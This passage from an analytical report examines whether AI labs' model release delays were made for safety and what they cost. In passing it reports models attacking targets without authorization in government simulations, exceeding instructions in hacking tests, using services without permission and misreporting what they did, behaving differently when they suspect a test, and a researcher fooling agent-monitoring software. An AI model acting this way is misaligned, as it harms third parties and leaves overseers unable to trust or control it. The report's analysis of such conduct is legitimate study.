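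The model also often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation. This makes AISI's results less alarming, since a model might do things in an apparent game that it would not do otherwise. Robert Kirk, who leads the AISI team responsible, still found the behavior concerning. According to Jackson, Kirk pointed out that the model was unsure in its reasoning and also attacked targets it had described as real. Test awareness affects OpenAI's results in the opposite direction, because a model that suspects a test of its honesty may behave better than usual.

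The British results mainly change the baseline for judging GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI withdrew because it was worse than GPT-6 Astra. If GPT-6 Astra already attempted unauthorized attacks in some settings, a successor with worse alignment scores was a more serious concern than OpenAI's own tests of GPT-6 Astra suggested.

### Pressure on OpenAI in late September

In the summer before OpenAI's announcement, AI agents from several developers had broken into outside systems during tests, and some developers had been slow to disclose what happened. On September 27 The Guardian reported that OpenAI had halted training of its latest models as reports of such incidents mounted. This was a new pause, about a month after the company had restarted its large training run. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) described the GPT-6.1 Astra decision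 as part of a wider industry effort to slow the development of autonomous systems until safety measures caught up.

OpenAI's annual developer conference and a White House meeting were both due the next day. Reece thought OpenAI had coordinated the Journal's story to prepare people for a conference without the new model. This is plausible, since an official gave an interview about it the evening before. But it explains when and how OpenAI released the news better than it explains the decision. If OpenAI had wanted only to manage expectations, it could have said nothing, because it had not yet launched GPT-6.1 Astra and customers would not have known what was wrong with it.

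Some people suspected a publicity stunt, as they had with GPT-2. Jackson expected this reaction and gave two reasons to doubt that it was a stunt. Many people who work on AI sincerely believe that it is dangerous, and investors had recently been reacting badly to talk about model safety. Users were also threatening to switch to Anthropic.

It is harder to rule out that OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because it was a poor product. On September 29 OpenAI added a section to the GPT-6 Astra system card about "dots," always-on agents powered by that model. People will not want such an agent if it uses outside services without permission and then misreports what it did. OpenAI would have had good commercial reasons to fix these faults even if they could never cause a catastrophe. As with the improvements to GPT-4 before its launch, the safety problem and the quality problem were largely the same.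 The stated reason could still be true, but this overlap makes the cancellation weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do with a dangerous model that customers liked.

Jackson thought OpenAI had probably made the right decision but objected to the company being the one to make it. OpenAI had repeatedly failed to contain its own models, and every developer has a financial incentive to have the best model on the market. Even if OpenAI kept behaving responsibly, Google, Meta or SpaceXAI might ignore similar test results to catch up. Jackson wanted governments to have the power to assess models and decide whether developers could release them.

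The GPT-6.1 Astra case supports part of this argument. OpenAI alone ran the tests, set the standard and decided what to publish, so if it had made the opposite decision on the same results, the public could not have known. A government regulator could have required it to disclose the scores. But the June order against Fable 5 shows that officials can also act on weak evidence and without explanation. A regulator would improve on the present system only if it had to publish its standards, which OpenAI did not do in this case either.

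### From GPT-6.1 to GPT-6.2

OpenAI had a GPT-6.2 model in ChatGPT by November. The company may have fixed the two faults in GPT-6.1 Astra by then, or it may have decided that better monitoring made up for them.

The best evidence of a repair would be results for GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 on the same tests of honesty and scope authorization. OpenAI provided some of this evidence in September, when it updated some of its alignment tests and added GPT-6 Astra's results on the new versions to that model's system card. If GPT-6.2 does at least as well on them, it has reversed GPT-6.1 Astra's decline. Readers would also need GPT-6.1 Astra's scores to tell whether that decline was serious or small.

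Matching GPT-6 Astra would also be a modest achievement, because that model scored perfectly on OpenAI's test for cheating and then attempted unauthorized attacks in AISI's simulations. It would be more convincing if AISI repeated its supply-chain tests and found fewer attacks, since OpenAI did not design those tests and could not have trained the model specifically to pass them.

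## Which delays can be shown to have been made for safety

OpenAI gave a believable reason for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, but published too little for outsiders to check it. The other cases have the same problem to varying degrees.

The length of a safety delay is how much sooner the developer would have released the model without the safety concern. Suppose a company finishes a model and wants to sell it immediately. It needs 60 days to build safeguards and 45 days to get enough computing power, and it works on both at the same time. It launches on day 60, but would have launched on day 45 without the safety concern, so safety delayed the launch by 15 days. The company could truthfully say that it spent 60 days on safeguards, but not that safety delayed the launch by 60 days.

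If a company needs 45 days to get enough computing power and 60 days to build safeguards, and does both at once, safety delays the launch by 15 days. During the first 45 days, either problem would have prevented a launch. If the safeguards had taken 45 days and the computing power 60, safety would have caused no delay, however sincere the company was. With the original times, if the company had needed the new computers before it could start on the safeguards, it would have launched on day 105, and safety would account for 60 days of the delay. Outsiders therefore need to know how long each job took and whether the two overlapped.

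This definition doesn't depend on whether the concern was justified or who had it. The government's worry about GPT-5.6 counts even though OpenAI was ready to launch. Fear of embarrassment does not count, although a chatbot's false answers can both harm users and embarrass its owner. A release only to selected partners counts if everyone else would have got the model sooner without the concern.

### Six tests

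Nobody can observe the launch that would have happened without the safety concern, so outsiders have to infer it. Six kinds of evidence help.

If a company delays a model that crosses a threshold set in an earlier rule, it is less likely to have invented the safety reason to hide another problem. The company adopted the rule before it knew when following it would be inconvenient. A vague rule is weaker evidence because the company can interpret it to suit the decision it prefers.

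**Published test results** let specialists judge whether the concern was reasonable, and a company that publishes false results risks being caught. For example, the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* notes that Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. Results are more persuasive if the company had them before it decided to wait.

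A company can choose which of its own results to publish. Confirmation by outside testers with access to the model reduces this problem, but less so if the company can edit or block their report.

**A stated condition for release that the developer later met** is evidence that a delay was made for safety, because the explanation can be checked against what the developer did. If a company says it is waiting for a safeguard and launches soon after the safeguard works, the timing supports its explanation. If it launches without the safeguard, or keeps waiting long after the safeguard is ready, the delay probably had another cause.

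A company that believes its own warning should act on it even where customers cannot see. OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. A company using Astra's hacking ability as an excuse to delay it would have had little reason to use that much computing power on monitoring. Axios reported that days before OpenAI announced the Astra delay, OpenAI staff told a security conference that the company was slowing its testing to improve security. The conduct has to match the particular fear, however. Letting staff use a model freely is consistent with worrying about criminals, but not with worrying about what the model itself might do.

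**No other explanation fits as well.** This test matters most because a company can pass the other five even if something other than safety determined the launch date. The best way to apply it is to look for a detail that fits only one of the explanations. A shortage of computing power, for example, would not lead Anthropic to sell the same model in two versions with different safeguards.

### A real risk may not be the cause

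Test results and outside confirmation mainly show that a risk was real, but they don't show that it caused the delay. A developer could delay a model for other reasons even when the risk is real, or delay it over a sincere concern that turns out to be mistaken.

Worry about misuse probably caused most of GPT-2's nine-month delay, even though there was little evidence that the model was dangerous. OpenAI had finished the model, had no product to protect and eventually released it for free. It is harder to show that Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview for safety. Outsiders confirmed that the model was much more dangerous than GPT-2, but Anthropic might have been unable to offer it to everyone in April 2026 even if it had been harmless.

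When a company delays a model because of its behavior, the risk itself can be hard to establish. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not yet make standardized safety claims that others can cleanly confirm or refute. No settled methods exist for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and good scores may only mean that the developer trained the model to do well on those tests. Outsiders would therefore have had trouble interpreting GPT-6.1 Astra's scores even if OpenAI had published them.

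### Why a costly delay is more believable

Outsiders have better reason to believe a company that says it delayed a model for safety if the model was finished and customers wanted it, because the company gave up much more than it would have by delaying a model it could not have sold anyway. The economist Michael Spence worked out this logic in *Job Market Signaling* (1973).

In Spence's simplest example, employers would pay 1 to a less productive worker and 2 to a more productive one, but they can't tell which is which. Reaching education level *y* costs the less productive worker *y* and the more productive worker *y*/2, because productive workers find studying easier. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone whose education reaches a required level, *y\**, and 1 to everyone else.

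- The less productive worker won't bother if 2 − *y\** is less than 1, which means that *y\** is more than 1.
- The more productive worker will get the education if 2 − *y\**/2 is more than 1, which means that *y\** is less than 2.

If the requirement is between 1 and 2, only productive workers meet it. Employers can then rely on the qualification even if the course taught nothing useful. The signal works because the qualification is harder for less productive workers to get, not simply because it is hard to get.

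The same reasoning applies to a delayed model. A company that fears its model could do harm counts avoiding that harm as a benefit, so it loses less overall by waiting. The figures below are invented and are for a one-month delay.

| Company | Lost sales | Value it places on avoiding harm | Net cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried, with a finished model | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Not worried, with a finished model | 10 | 0 | 10 |
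| Not worried, with a model it cannot yet sell | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose a reputation for caution is worth 7 to each company. The worried company will wait, and so will the company with nothing to sell, which will claim credit for caution. The unworried company with a finished model will release it. Outsiders therefore need to know whether a company that waited had a model ready. If the reputation is worth 12, all three will wait, and outsiders can no longer tell from a delay which company was worried.

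CSET distinguishes several ways to make a signal costly. A company can make a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, accept a cost at the start, or take on a continuing one. OpenAI's safety framework is a public commitment, and its monitoring is a continuing cost. The strength of a public commitment depends on the penalty for dropping it. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its promise to pause training, and it was still able to launch new models that June.

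A delay can benefit a company, because a warning that a model is too powerful to release also advertises the model. According to a Fudan University analysis, Anthropic has built a story about AI safety that strengthens its market position. A delay can also help a company keep its employees. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI's August 2026 pause was a legitimate safety effort, but that more of its researchers would have left without it. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. It is unclear whether those plans made the pause more or less costly, since some investors might have welcomed a cautious company and others might have worried about lost sales.

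Warnings can also harm the companies that issue them. *The Munition in Every Press Release* suggests that Anthropic spent two years building the government's case against it by describing its own models as dangerous. The government never published the letter it sent Anthropic in June 2026, so nobody can properly test this theory. But if companies expect a warning to bring government action, they will risk more by issuing one, and their warnings will be easier to believe.

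The meaning of a delay can also change over time. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) asks how easily a company could fake a signal of good intentions and how perverse incentives might change what the signal means. In 2019 OpenAI could not be sure whether withholding GPT-2 would bring praise or ridicule. By 2026 companies knew that a safety delay would make headlines, so the announcement alone was weaker evidence that they were really concerned about safety.

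### How the cases score

The table gives each case 2 points for strong evidence on a test, 1 for partial evidence and 0 for little or none, so the maximum is 12. It lists the two delays of OpenAI's open-weight model separately. The scores are judgments based on the public record.

| Case | Rule | Results | Outsiders | Condition | Conduct | No equal rival | Total | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
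| GPT-2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 7 | OpenAI had little to gain commercially from nine months of waiting |
| LaMDA | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | Google's fear for its reputation and search business fits equally well |
| DALL-E 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 7 | OpenAI widened access as it found few violations, but limited computing power could also explain a waiting list |
| Imagen | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 5 | Google kept the model closed even after a free rival appeared, though fear of embarrassment could explain this too |
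| Claude (2022) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Almost all the evidence is what Anthropic's leaders said later |
| GPT-4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 | OpenAI did real safety work, but the same work improved the product |
| Voice Engine | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | OpenAI gave up a sale it had already priced, but may also have feared lawsuits |
| Open-weight model, June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | OpenAI cited a research result, not safety |
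| Open-weight model, July 2025 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 8 | The published tests match the stated reason, but OpenAI did not date them |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 8 | Outsiders confirmed the danger, but a computing shortage could have delayed the model anyway |
| GPT-5.6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | The government caused the delay but did not publish its findings |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 10 | OpenAI followed a written rule and restricted its own staff, but a government review overlapped with the wait |
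| GPT-6.1 Astra | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | OpenAI named specific faults but published no scores, and the faults also made for a poor product |

The totals measure how much evidence the public has, not how likely safety was to be the cause. Voice Engine scores only 4, mostly because OpenAI published little, but the abandoned sale is good evidence that something other than a technical problem stopped the launch. Older cases score lower on rules because safety frameworks did not exist before 2023.

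Analytics Insight, citing unnamed sources, reported that a research breakthrough also contributed to the July delay of the open-weight model. The report may only be repeating Altman's explanation for the June delay, so it has little effect on the score.

GPT-6 Astra has the strongest evidence that safety was a cause, but other cases have better evidence of how much delay safety caused. Measuring that requires knowing when the developer would otherwise have launched. For the July delay of the open-weight model, that date is roughly known, because Altman had planned a launch for the following week. OpenAI also began its limited preview of GPT-5.6 on a known date, although it might have chosen a phased release anyway. No such date is public for GPT-4, Mythos Preview or GPT-6 Astra. To make its account more credible to outsiders, a company could record its planned launch date with an independent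 body before safety testing begins.

### Claude in 2022

Claude is the hardest case because Anthropic's account is plausible but rests mostly on testimony. Anthropic published no test results or launch plan in 2022, and no outsider confirmed the reason for the wait. The company explained its timing only after it began deploying Claude, so outsiders could not have used the explanation to predict the launch.

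Brown's admission that Anthropic lacked infrastructure deserves more weight than Amodei's account, because the company has an interest in looking responsible.

Private statements by Anthropic's leaders may be further evidence. A summary of *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a claim that the leaders repeatedly gave early investors, staff and others the impression that Anthropic would release only "second-best" models. The post argues that Anthropic later broke this understanding by releasing Claude 3 Opus. Any such statements made before ChatGPT came out would support Amodei's account of the company's thinking in 2022. But the evidence consists of recollections of private conversations, and people disagree about whether Anthropic ever made a promise.

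CSET's study of costly signals treats the delay as a signal, which Anthropic was willing to send even though it would lose business later as a result. But in Spence's example, a worker who never shows employers a qualification gets no benefit from it. Anthropic kept quiet about the delay in 2022, so it probably didn't make the original decision for publicity. A desire for credit could still have affected how the company later described that decision.

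Anthropic could probably have offered at least a small demonstration several months earlier, and fear of a race is the best available explanation for why it did not. It is therefore more likely than not that there was some delay for safety, but this evidence falls well short of proof. Dated records could settle the question, such as a 2022 launch plan, a message to investors, or notes from the meeting where Anthropic's leaders decided to wait.

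### What METR's reviews can check

Outsiders can examine a developer's safety claims much more closely now than in 2022. METR published several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports in 2026, with different levels of access.

In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted report on the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 sabotaging people's work. In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's argument about the catastrophic risk from models that automate AI research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version of each report, so the reviews could change what the company told the public.

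Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the internal version of the August report to work from when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have blocked their review or removed parts of it, but it removed nothing, and they did not change their conclusions during the company's review. They described the review as relatively lightweight.

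In November METR published another review after receiving a private version of the August report and extensive other data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This matters for delays because a developer that is slow to recognize a crossed threshold can avoid or postpone the duties that come with it. Anthropic could redact private information from the review, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

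People who can read a company's private documents may find differences from its public statements. In its public report, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. A similar comparison could show whether a company's internal reason for a delay matched its public one. The public learned about the cost of running Mythos Preview from a leaked draft, not from a formal review.

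Anthropic announced wider access for METR in October, before the November review. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, reports that METR's researchers will be able to use the company's internal systems much as employees do. Depending on the terms, they might be able to see launch plans and discussions about changing them.

So far METR has used its access to AI companies to study risks, not to examine launch dates. One researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its AI agents and disabled or fooled it with modest effort, according to METR (2026). The researcher's notes would have revealed the plan if the software had monitored them too. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without permission.

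Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission, can also request an outside review of the risk report. Mowshowitz notes that it did not request one for the August report.

### Government tests and disclosure laws

Government institutes can confirm that a model is dangerous without depending on the developer's tests. In one set of tests by Britain's AISI, Mythos 5 took actions beyond its instructions in 9 of 43 attempts at a hacking challenge, and those actions affected real people and organizations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and the safeguards used on Fable 5 were off. The results are good evidence that the underlying model needed safeguards, but they cannot show whether Anthropic would have released it sooner without those safeguards.

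A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration of its plan to delay GPT-6 Astra. This confirms that OpenAI planned the delay, but it does not show why.

Latent (2026), a newsletter about generative AI, predicted in May that tests by the US government's CAISI would lengthen the wait before launches, even though the law did not require the tests. The extra time counts as a safety delay if the company would have skipped the test for a harmless model, but if every new model has to wait in the same queue, the wait is weak evidence of how dangerous any particular one is.

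California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers releasing a new frontier model to publish a report that includes summaries of their catastrophic risk assessment and the role of any outside evaluators. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state and send it summaries of the risks from using models internally. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company could violate it by inventing a danger to excuse a late product. It would be much harder to act against a company that described a real danger but did not mention that it was also short of computing power.

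The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to give regulators a report on a model's risks, including why they consider the remaining risk acceptable, before putting the model on the market. In August 2026 the EU gained powers to inspect models due for release, restrict access to its market and fine developers, according to an article republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

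None of these checks routinely shows why a developer chose a release date. California and the EU ask developers to explain why a model is safe enough to release, but not why they didn't release it sooner. If a company cancels a model before launch, it may never have to publish a report on it. Regulators or evaluators with enough access could ask for the original launch plan, but nothing in the public record suggests that any have.

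In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra but said that people needed a way to determine how companies make such choices. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, also supported the decision but noted that OpenAI had not released enough information to show how likely the model was to cause harm.

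### Delays and objections that never become public

The table includes only publicly known cases. A company can move an unannounced launch date without anyone outside noticing. The public learned about GPT-4's long wait only when OpenAI launched the model. It learned from Anthropic's risk report, which covers some unreleased models, that the company was keeping Model 2 for internal use.

Companies have more reason to announce a delay that makes them look responsible than one caused by a weak product, so safety delays may be overrepresented among the known cases. But some real safety delays also stay secret, perhaps because explaining them would reveal a dangerous ability or help a competitor. Nobody can calculate what share of all delays were for safety without knowing how many of each kind went unreported.

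Overruled objections leave an even bigger gap. Suppose a company's safety staff ask to delay ten models, and its leaders agree to three of the delays and announce them. The public sees three examples of caution and none of the seven refusals. All three delays could pass all six tests even though the company overruled its safety staff most of the time.

Outsiders sometimes learn about such disputes from former employees, but this can take years. Kokotajlo's account of Microsoft's early tests in India became public in 2024, about two years after the tests took place. Senate Bill 53 protects some employees who report serious dangers, so more cases may become public. But the law may not protect an employee who reports losing an ordinary argument over whether to test a model for another two weeks.

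Developers could make it easier to verify that a delay was made for safety by keeping a dated record of every request for a delay, including those their leaders rejected, and letting an independent reviewer read it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group already makes recommendations that the chief executive can overrule. Publishing even the number accepted and rejected each year would show how often safety advice changes a launch, without revealing dangerous details about any model.

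## What the delays cost in revenue and standing

None of these developers has published what it lost by holding back a particular model. A simple formula shows what outsiders would need to know to work it out:

*Net cost = (monthly revenue the model would have added × months of delay × share never recovered) + spending on safeguards − gains from restricted sales and publicity*

The first term counts only extra revenue. If a customer would have switched from one of the company's older models, the company loses only the difference in what that customer pays. Some customers wait for the new model and spend later, so the company recovers part of the loss. The share never recovered can exceed 1, because a customer who leaves for a rival during the delay may stay away for years. Spending on safeguards counts only if the company would not have spent the money without the safety concern.

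Lost revenue also overstates lost profit, because a company that isn't running the new model can use those computers to serve older models or train the next one.

### An example with invented figures

Suppose a company delays a model for two months, and the model would have added $200 million a month. The company never recovers 60% of that $400 million, a loss of $240 million. It also spends $50 million on safeguards and gains $30 million from publicity and sales to selected partners, so the net cost is $260 million. The table changes one of these figures at a time.

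| Term (all figures invented) | Starting figure | Lower and higher figure | Resulting net cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly revenue | $200 million | $100 million and $300 million | $140 million and $380 million |
| Months of delay | 2 | 1 and 3 | $140 million and $380 million |
| Share never recovered | 0.6 | 0.1 and 1.5 | $60 million and $620 million |
| Spending on safeguards | $50 million | $25 million and $100 million | $235 million and $310 million |
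| Gains | $30 million | $0 and $100 million | $290 million and $190 million |

The share of revenue never recovered matters most here because it is much harder to predict than monthly revenue or the length of the delay. Doubling any of the three has the same effect on the loss. Whether customers come back depends largely on whether a rival offers something as good in the meantime.

The next table lists the cases roughly in order of how measurable the cost is. Measured figures come from the calendar, a company's accounts or a published price, while estimates depend on someone's judgment.

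| Case | Length | Lost revenue | Other spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 suspension | 19 days (measured) | Probably well below $2.4 billion (estimated) | New classifier (unknown) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Four months (estimated) | Unknown | Up to $100 million in credits, $4 million in donations (measured as pledges) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27 days from warning to launch (measured); delay due to safety unknown | Unknown | About 20% of the computing power monitored (estimated) |
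| GPT-6.1 Astra | 50 days from cancellation to GPT-6.2 (measured) | Unknown | Unknown |
| Claude (2022) | Several months (estimated) | Unknown | Unknown |
| LaMDA | 22 months from demonstration to Bard (measured) | Unknown | Unknown |
| Voice Engine | About 21 months to Custom Voices (measured) | Probably tens of millions of dollars a year at most (estimated) | Unknown |
| Open-weight model, July 2025 | About three weeks (measured) | Close to zero (estimated) | Unknown |

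### Fable 5: 19 days without the flagship

The suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 is the closest thing to an experiment on what a delay costs, because the government chose the timing. A company that plans its own delay can pick a time when it would lose little revenue by waiting, such as when it is already short of computing power. Anthropic says the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, after it had launched and priced the model. Its other models stayed on sale, so the suspension removed only its newest products.

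It is still a poor experiment, because three days of sales are too few to show what Fable 5 would have earned. Subscribers were also due to get the model at no extra cost until June 22, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5*, so Anthropic lost little immediate revenue from them during the first ten days of the suspension. API customers paid from the start, at $10 per million *tokens* they sent and $50 per million they received. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.

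Anthropic's total revenue during the suspension is a generous upper limit on the immediate loss. Anthropic said its *run-rate*, which projects recent revenue over a full year, had passed $47 billion in May, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. That is about $129 million a day, or $2.4 billion over 19 days. If Fable 5 had raised revenue by a tenth, an illustrative figure, the suspension would have cost about $245 million. Even a tenth may be too high for such a new model. Much of its use would have replaced use of Claude Opus, and customers who went back to Opus still paid Anthropic, though at half the price per output token.

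Anthropic's *S-1*, the document a US company files before it sells shares to the public, lists the suspension as a business risk. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) describes the warning but cites no figure for lost sales. Anthropic wrote that similar actions could happen again and cause "significant reputational harm." It also warned of "material revenue losses," but tied them to two events in February, when the president told federal agencies to stop using Claude and the Pentagon named the company a supply-chain risk.

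The company's later results don't show an obvious loss either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the second quarter (implying about $11.6 billion). Mowshowitz considers this growth slow by Anthropic's standards and attributes it to unpopular Opus models, data retention issues with Fable and strong competition from OpenAI's Astra. He also mentions claims that customers use less AI in summer, but does not blame the suspension, nearly all of which fell in the second quarter. Any customers who left in June and did not return would also have reduced third-quarter revenue, but Anthropic has not published figures that would separate this effect from the others.

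The forecasting company FutureSearch tried to measure the damage by running its financial forecast for Anthropic before and after the order. In FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026), the central forecast for annual revenue in May 2027 stayed at $93 billion. The bad outcomes became worse or more likely:

- The chance that Anthropic would sell shares to the public by May 21, 2027 fell from about 88% to 78%.
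- The low end of the forecast for its market value 90 days after the sale fell from $750 billion to $627 billion.
- After the government lifted the order, that low end recovered to about $720 billion.

These numbers come from one forecaster's model, so they reflect an informed outsider's level of concern rather than Anthropic's actual losses. The central forecast of market value rose during the suspension, but FutureSearch attributes the rise to SpaceX's successful share sale and not to anything at Anthropic.

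Anthropic priced its initial public offering (IPO) on November 18, about four weeks before the forecast's central date. The price of $83 a share was above the expected range and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). The suspension evidently did not prevent a very successful sale. The price could have been higher without the suspension, but nothing in the public record suggests a large difference.

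Anthropic probably lost only a small share of revenue permanently, because customers had no equally good alternative. OpenAI could not offer GPT-5.6 to everyone until July 9, eight days after Fable 5 returned. Anthropic could have lost much more if the suspension had affected it alone and an equally good rival model had been available to everyone.

Fortune (2026) suggested in June that the precedent might also make OpenAI hesitate to launch its next model, for fear of losing billions to a similar order. It also suggested that foreign customers might turn to suppliers in their own countries, though it added that Europe had no real alternative of its own. Bove noted that investors now had to consider the risk that the government could switch off Anthropic's models at any time.

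### Mythos Preview: prices, credits and rapid growth

Anthropic sold Mythos Preview, but only to its partners. In its Project Glasswing announcement, the company set a price of $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It also pledged up to $100 million in usage credits, so the partners could do much of their work for free, and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The credits cost Anthropic less than their face value, because it only had to supply the computing power. The company also benefited from some of the credits, because partners used them to test the model on real software.

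The lost sales could have been much larger than the credits. Anthropic's annualized revenue was $9 billion at the end of 2025, $30 billion early in the second quarter of 2026 and $47 billion by late May, according to InterCapital, an investment firm. At the $30 billion rate, revenue would be $2.5 billion a month, or $10 billion over the four months that Amodei counts as the delay. If a general release of Mythos Preview had raised revenue by 1%, it would have brought in another $100 million over that period. A 10% increase would have brought in about $1 billion.

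How much of that money Anthropic could have earned depends on how short it was of computing power. If its servers were already full, it could have offered Mythos Preview to the public only by taking capacity from other Claude models. It would then have gained only the difference between what a server earned running Mythos Preview and what it earned running Opus. That difference could have been small or even negative, because Mythos Preview was so expensive to run. The shortage therefore lowers the cost of the delay, but it also makes Anthropic's stated reason for the delay harder to confirm.

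Anthropic's valuation rose sharply over the same period. *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first* (Garfinkle, 2026) puts it at $183 billion when Fortune profiled the company in December 2025 and $965 billion by June. The higher figure comes from a May funding round that raised $65 billion. AllMind reports that Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest shareholders, recorded upward adjustments of about $50.5 billion in the second quarter. These measured figures cannot show whether the restriction helped. Claude's coding products were growing very fast anyway, and investors may have valued the evidence that Anthropic could build such a model more than its decision to restrict it.

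The growth shows that a company whose other products are selling well can delay its best model by four months without disaster. The same may not hold for a smaller company with a single product.

### GPT-6 Astra: a short delay and a lasting expense

Astra launched 27 days after OpenAI's warning about it, but nobody outside the company knows how many of those days were lost because of safety. In mid-August OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research," but it gave no dollar figure. The phrase covers research as a whole, including work on later models that customers had not been promised.

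OpenAI estimated that its monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of the *inference* computing power it monitors. Inference is the work a model does when it produces text, as opposed to the calculations that adjust its weights. To limit the computing power needed, the monitoring works in stages. Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass only suspicious cases to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the model's reasoning and actions. The overhead varies a lot between tasks.

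The 20% applies only to the inference that OpenAI monitors. If that inference made up half of the company's computing, a share invented for illustration, monitoring would add about 10% to the total. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI said it would not bill customers for the system. The company therefore has to absorb the expense.

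A delay ends when the model launches, but monitoring continues. Monitoring customers' agents comes "with significant compute cost," according to OpenAI's system card for Astra. Suppose that running a model costs half of what customers pay for it, and that monitoring adds 20% to the running cost. Monitoring then takes 10% of revenue, so ten months of it would cost OpenAI as much as the revenue lost in a one-month delay. Over a model's long life, monitoring could therefore cost more than a delay of a few weeks.

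Safety restrictions also burden customers. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it intended in the long run, including for people whose work was unrelated to security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that the limits would also block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to repair their systems. Nobody has published an estimate of how many flaws went unfixed as a result.

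Companies can also sell restricted access. OpenAI regards sales of AI for cyber defense as a critical source of revenue and a main priority for its new chief revenue officer, Dali Rajic, according to Fortune (2026). Large organizations may find the strongest version more attractive if only a short list of approved users can get it. How much OpenAI earns from such customers is unknown.

The delay did not noticeably weaken the launch. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) describes OpenAI promoting Astra as the likely beginning of artificial general intelligence and the best model in the world at using a computer. Mowshowitz lists Astra among the reasons Anthropic had a difficult third quarter, so OpenAI seems to have gained on its main rival in the quarter it slowed down.

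### GPT-6.1 Astra: 50 days to a replacement

OpenAI had GPT-6.2 on sale by about November 17, 50 days after it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Astra had been due in October, according to *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026). Customers waited between 17 and 47 days longer than planned, depending on which day in October OpenAI had intended to launch.

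GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale throughout, so OpenAI lost only the extra revenue that a somewhat better model would have brought. It may have lost more in competitive standing. On November 17, the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second to Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic had introduced eight days earlier (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). If OpenAI had launched GPT-6.1 Astra in October, it would have competed against an older Claude model for a few weeks, though nobody outside the company knows whether it would have beaten that model.

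The reception of GPT-6.2 complicates any estimate. *OpenAI may be in cost control mode* (2026), a blog post by micjm, who runs a contest between AI agents, reports that users widely panned the new models. In the contest, the models wrote and reasoned less per task than GPT-6 Astra, which micjm takes as a sign that OpenAI had tuned them to save money. If so, some of OpenAI's weakness in November came from that decision, not from the cancellation. One contest is weak evidence of OpenAI's motive, but it is a good reason not to attribute GPT-6.2's second place to safety.

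The cancellation also brought some unwelcome publicity. Headlines such as "OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior" (Moon, 2026) made OpenAI look responsible to customers but its newest model look deceptive.

### Claude and LaMDA: what waiting cost in the consumer market

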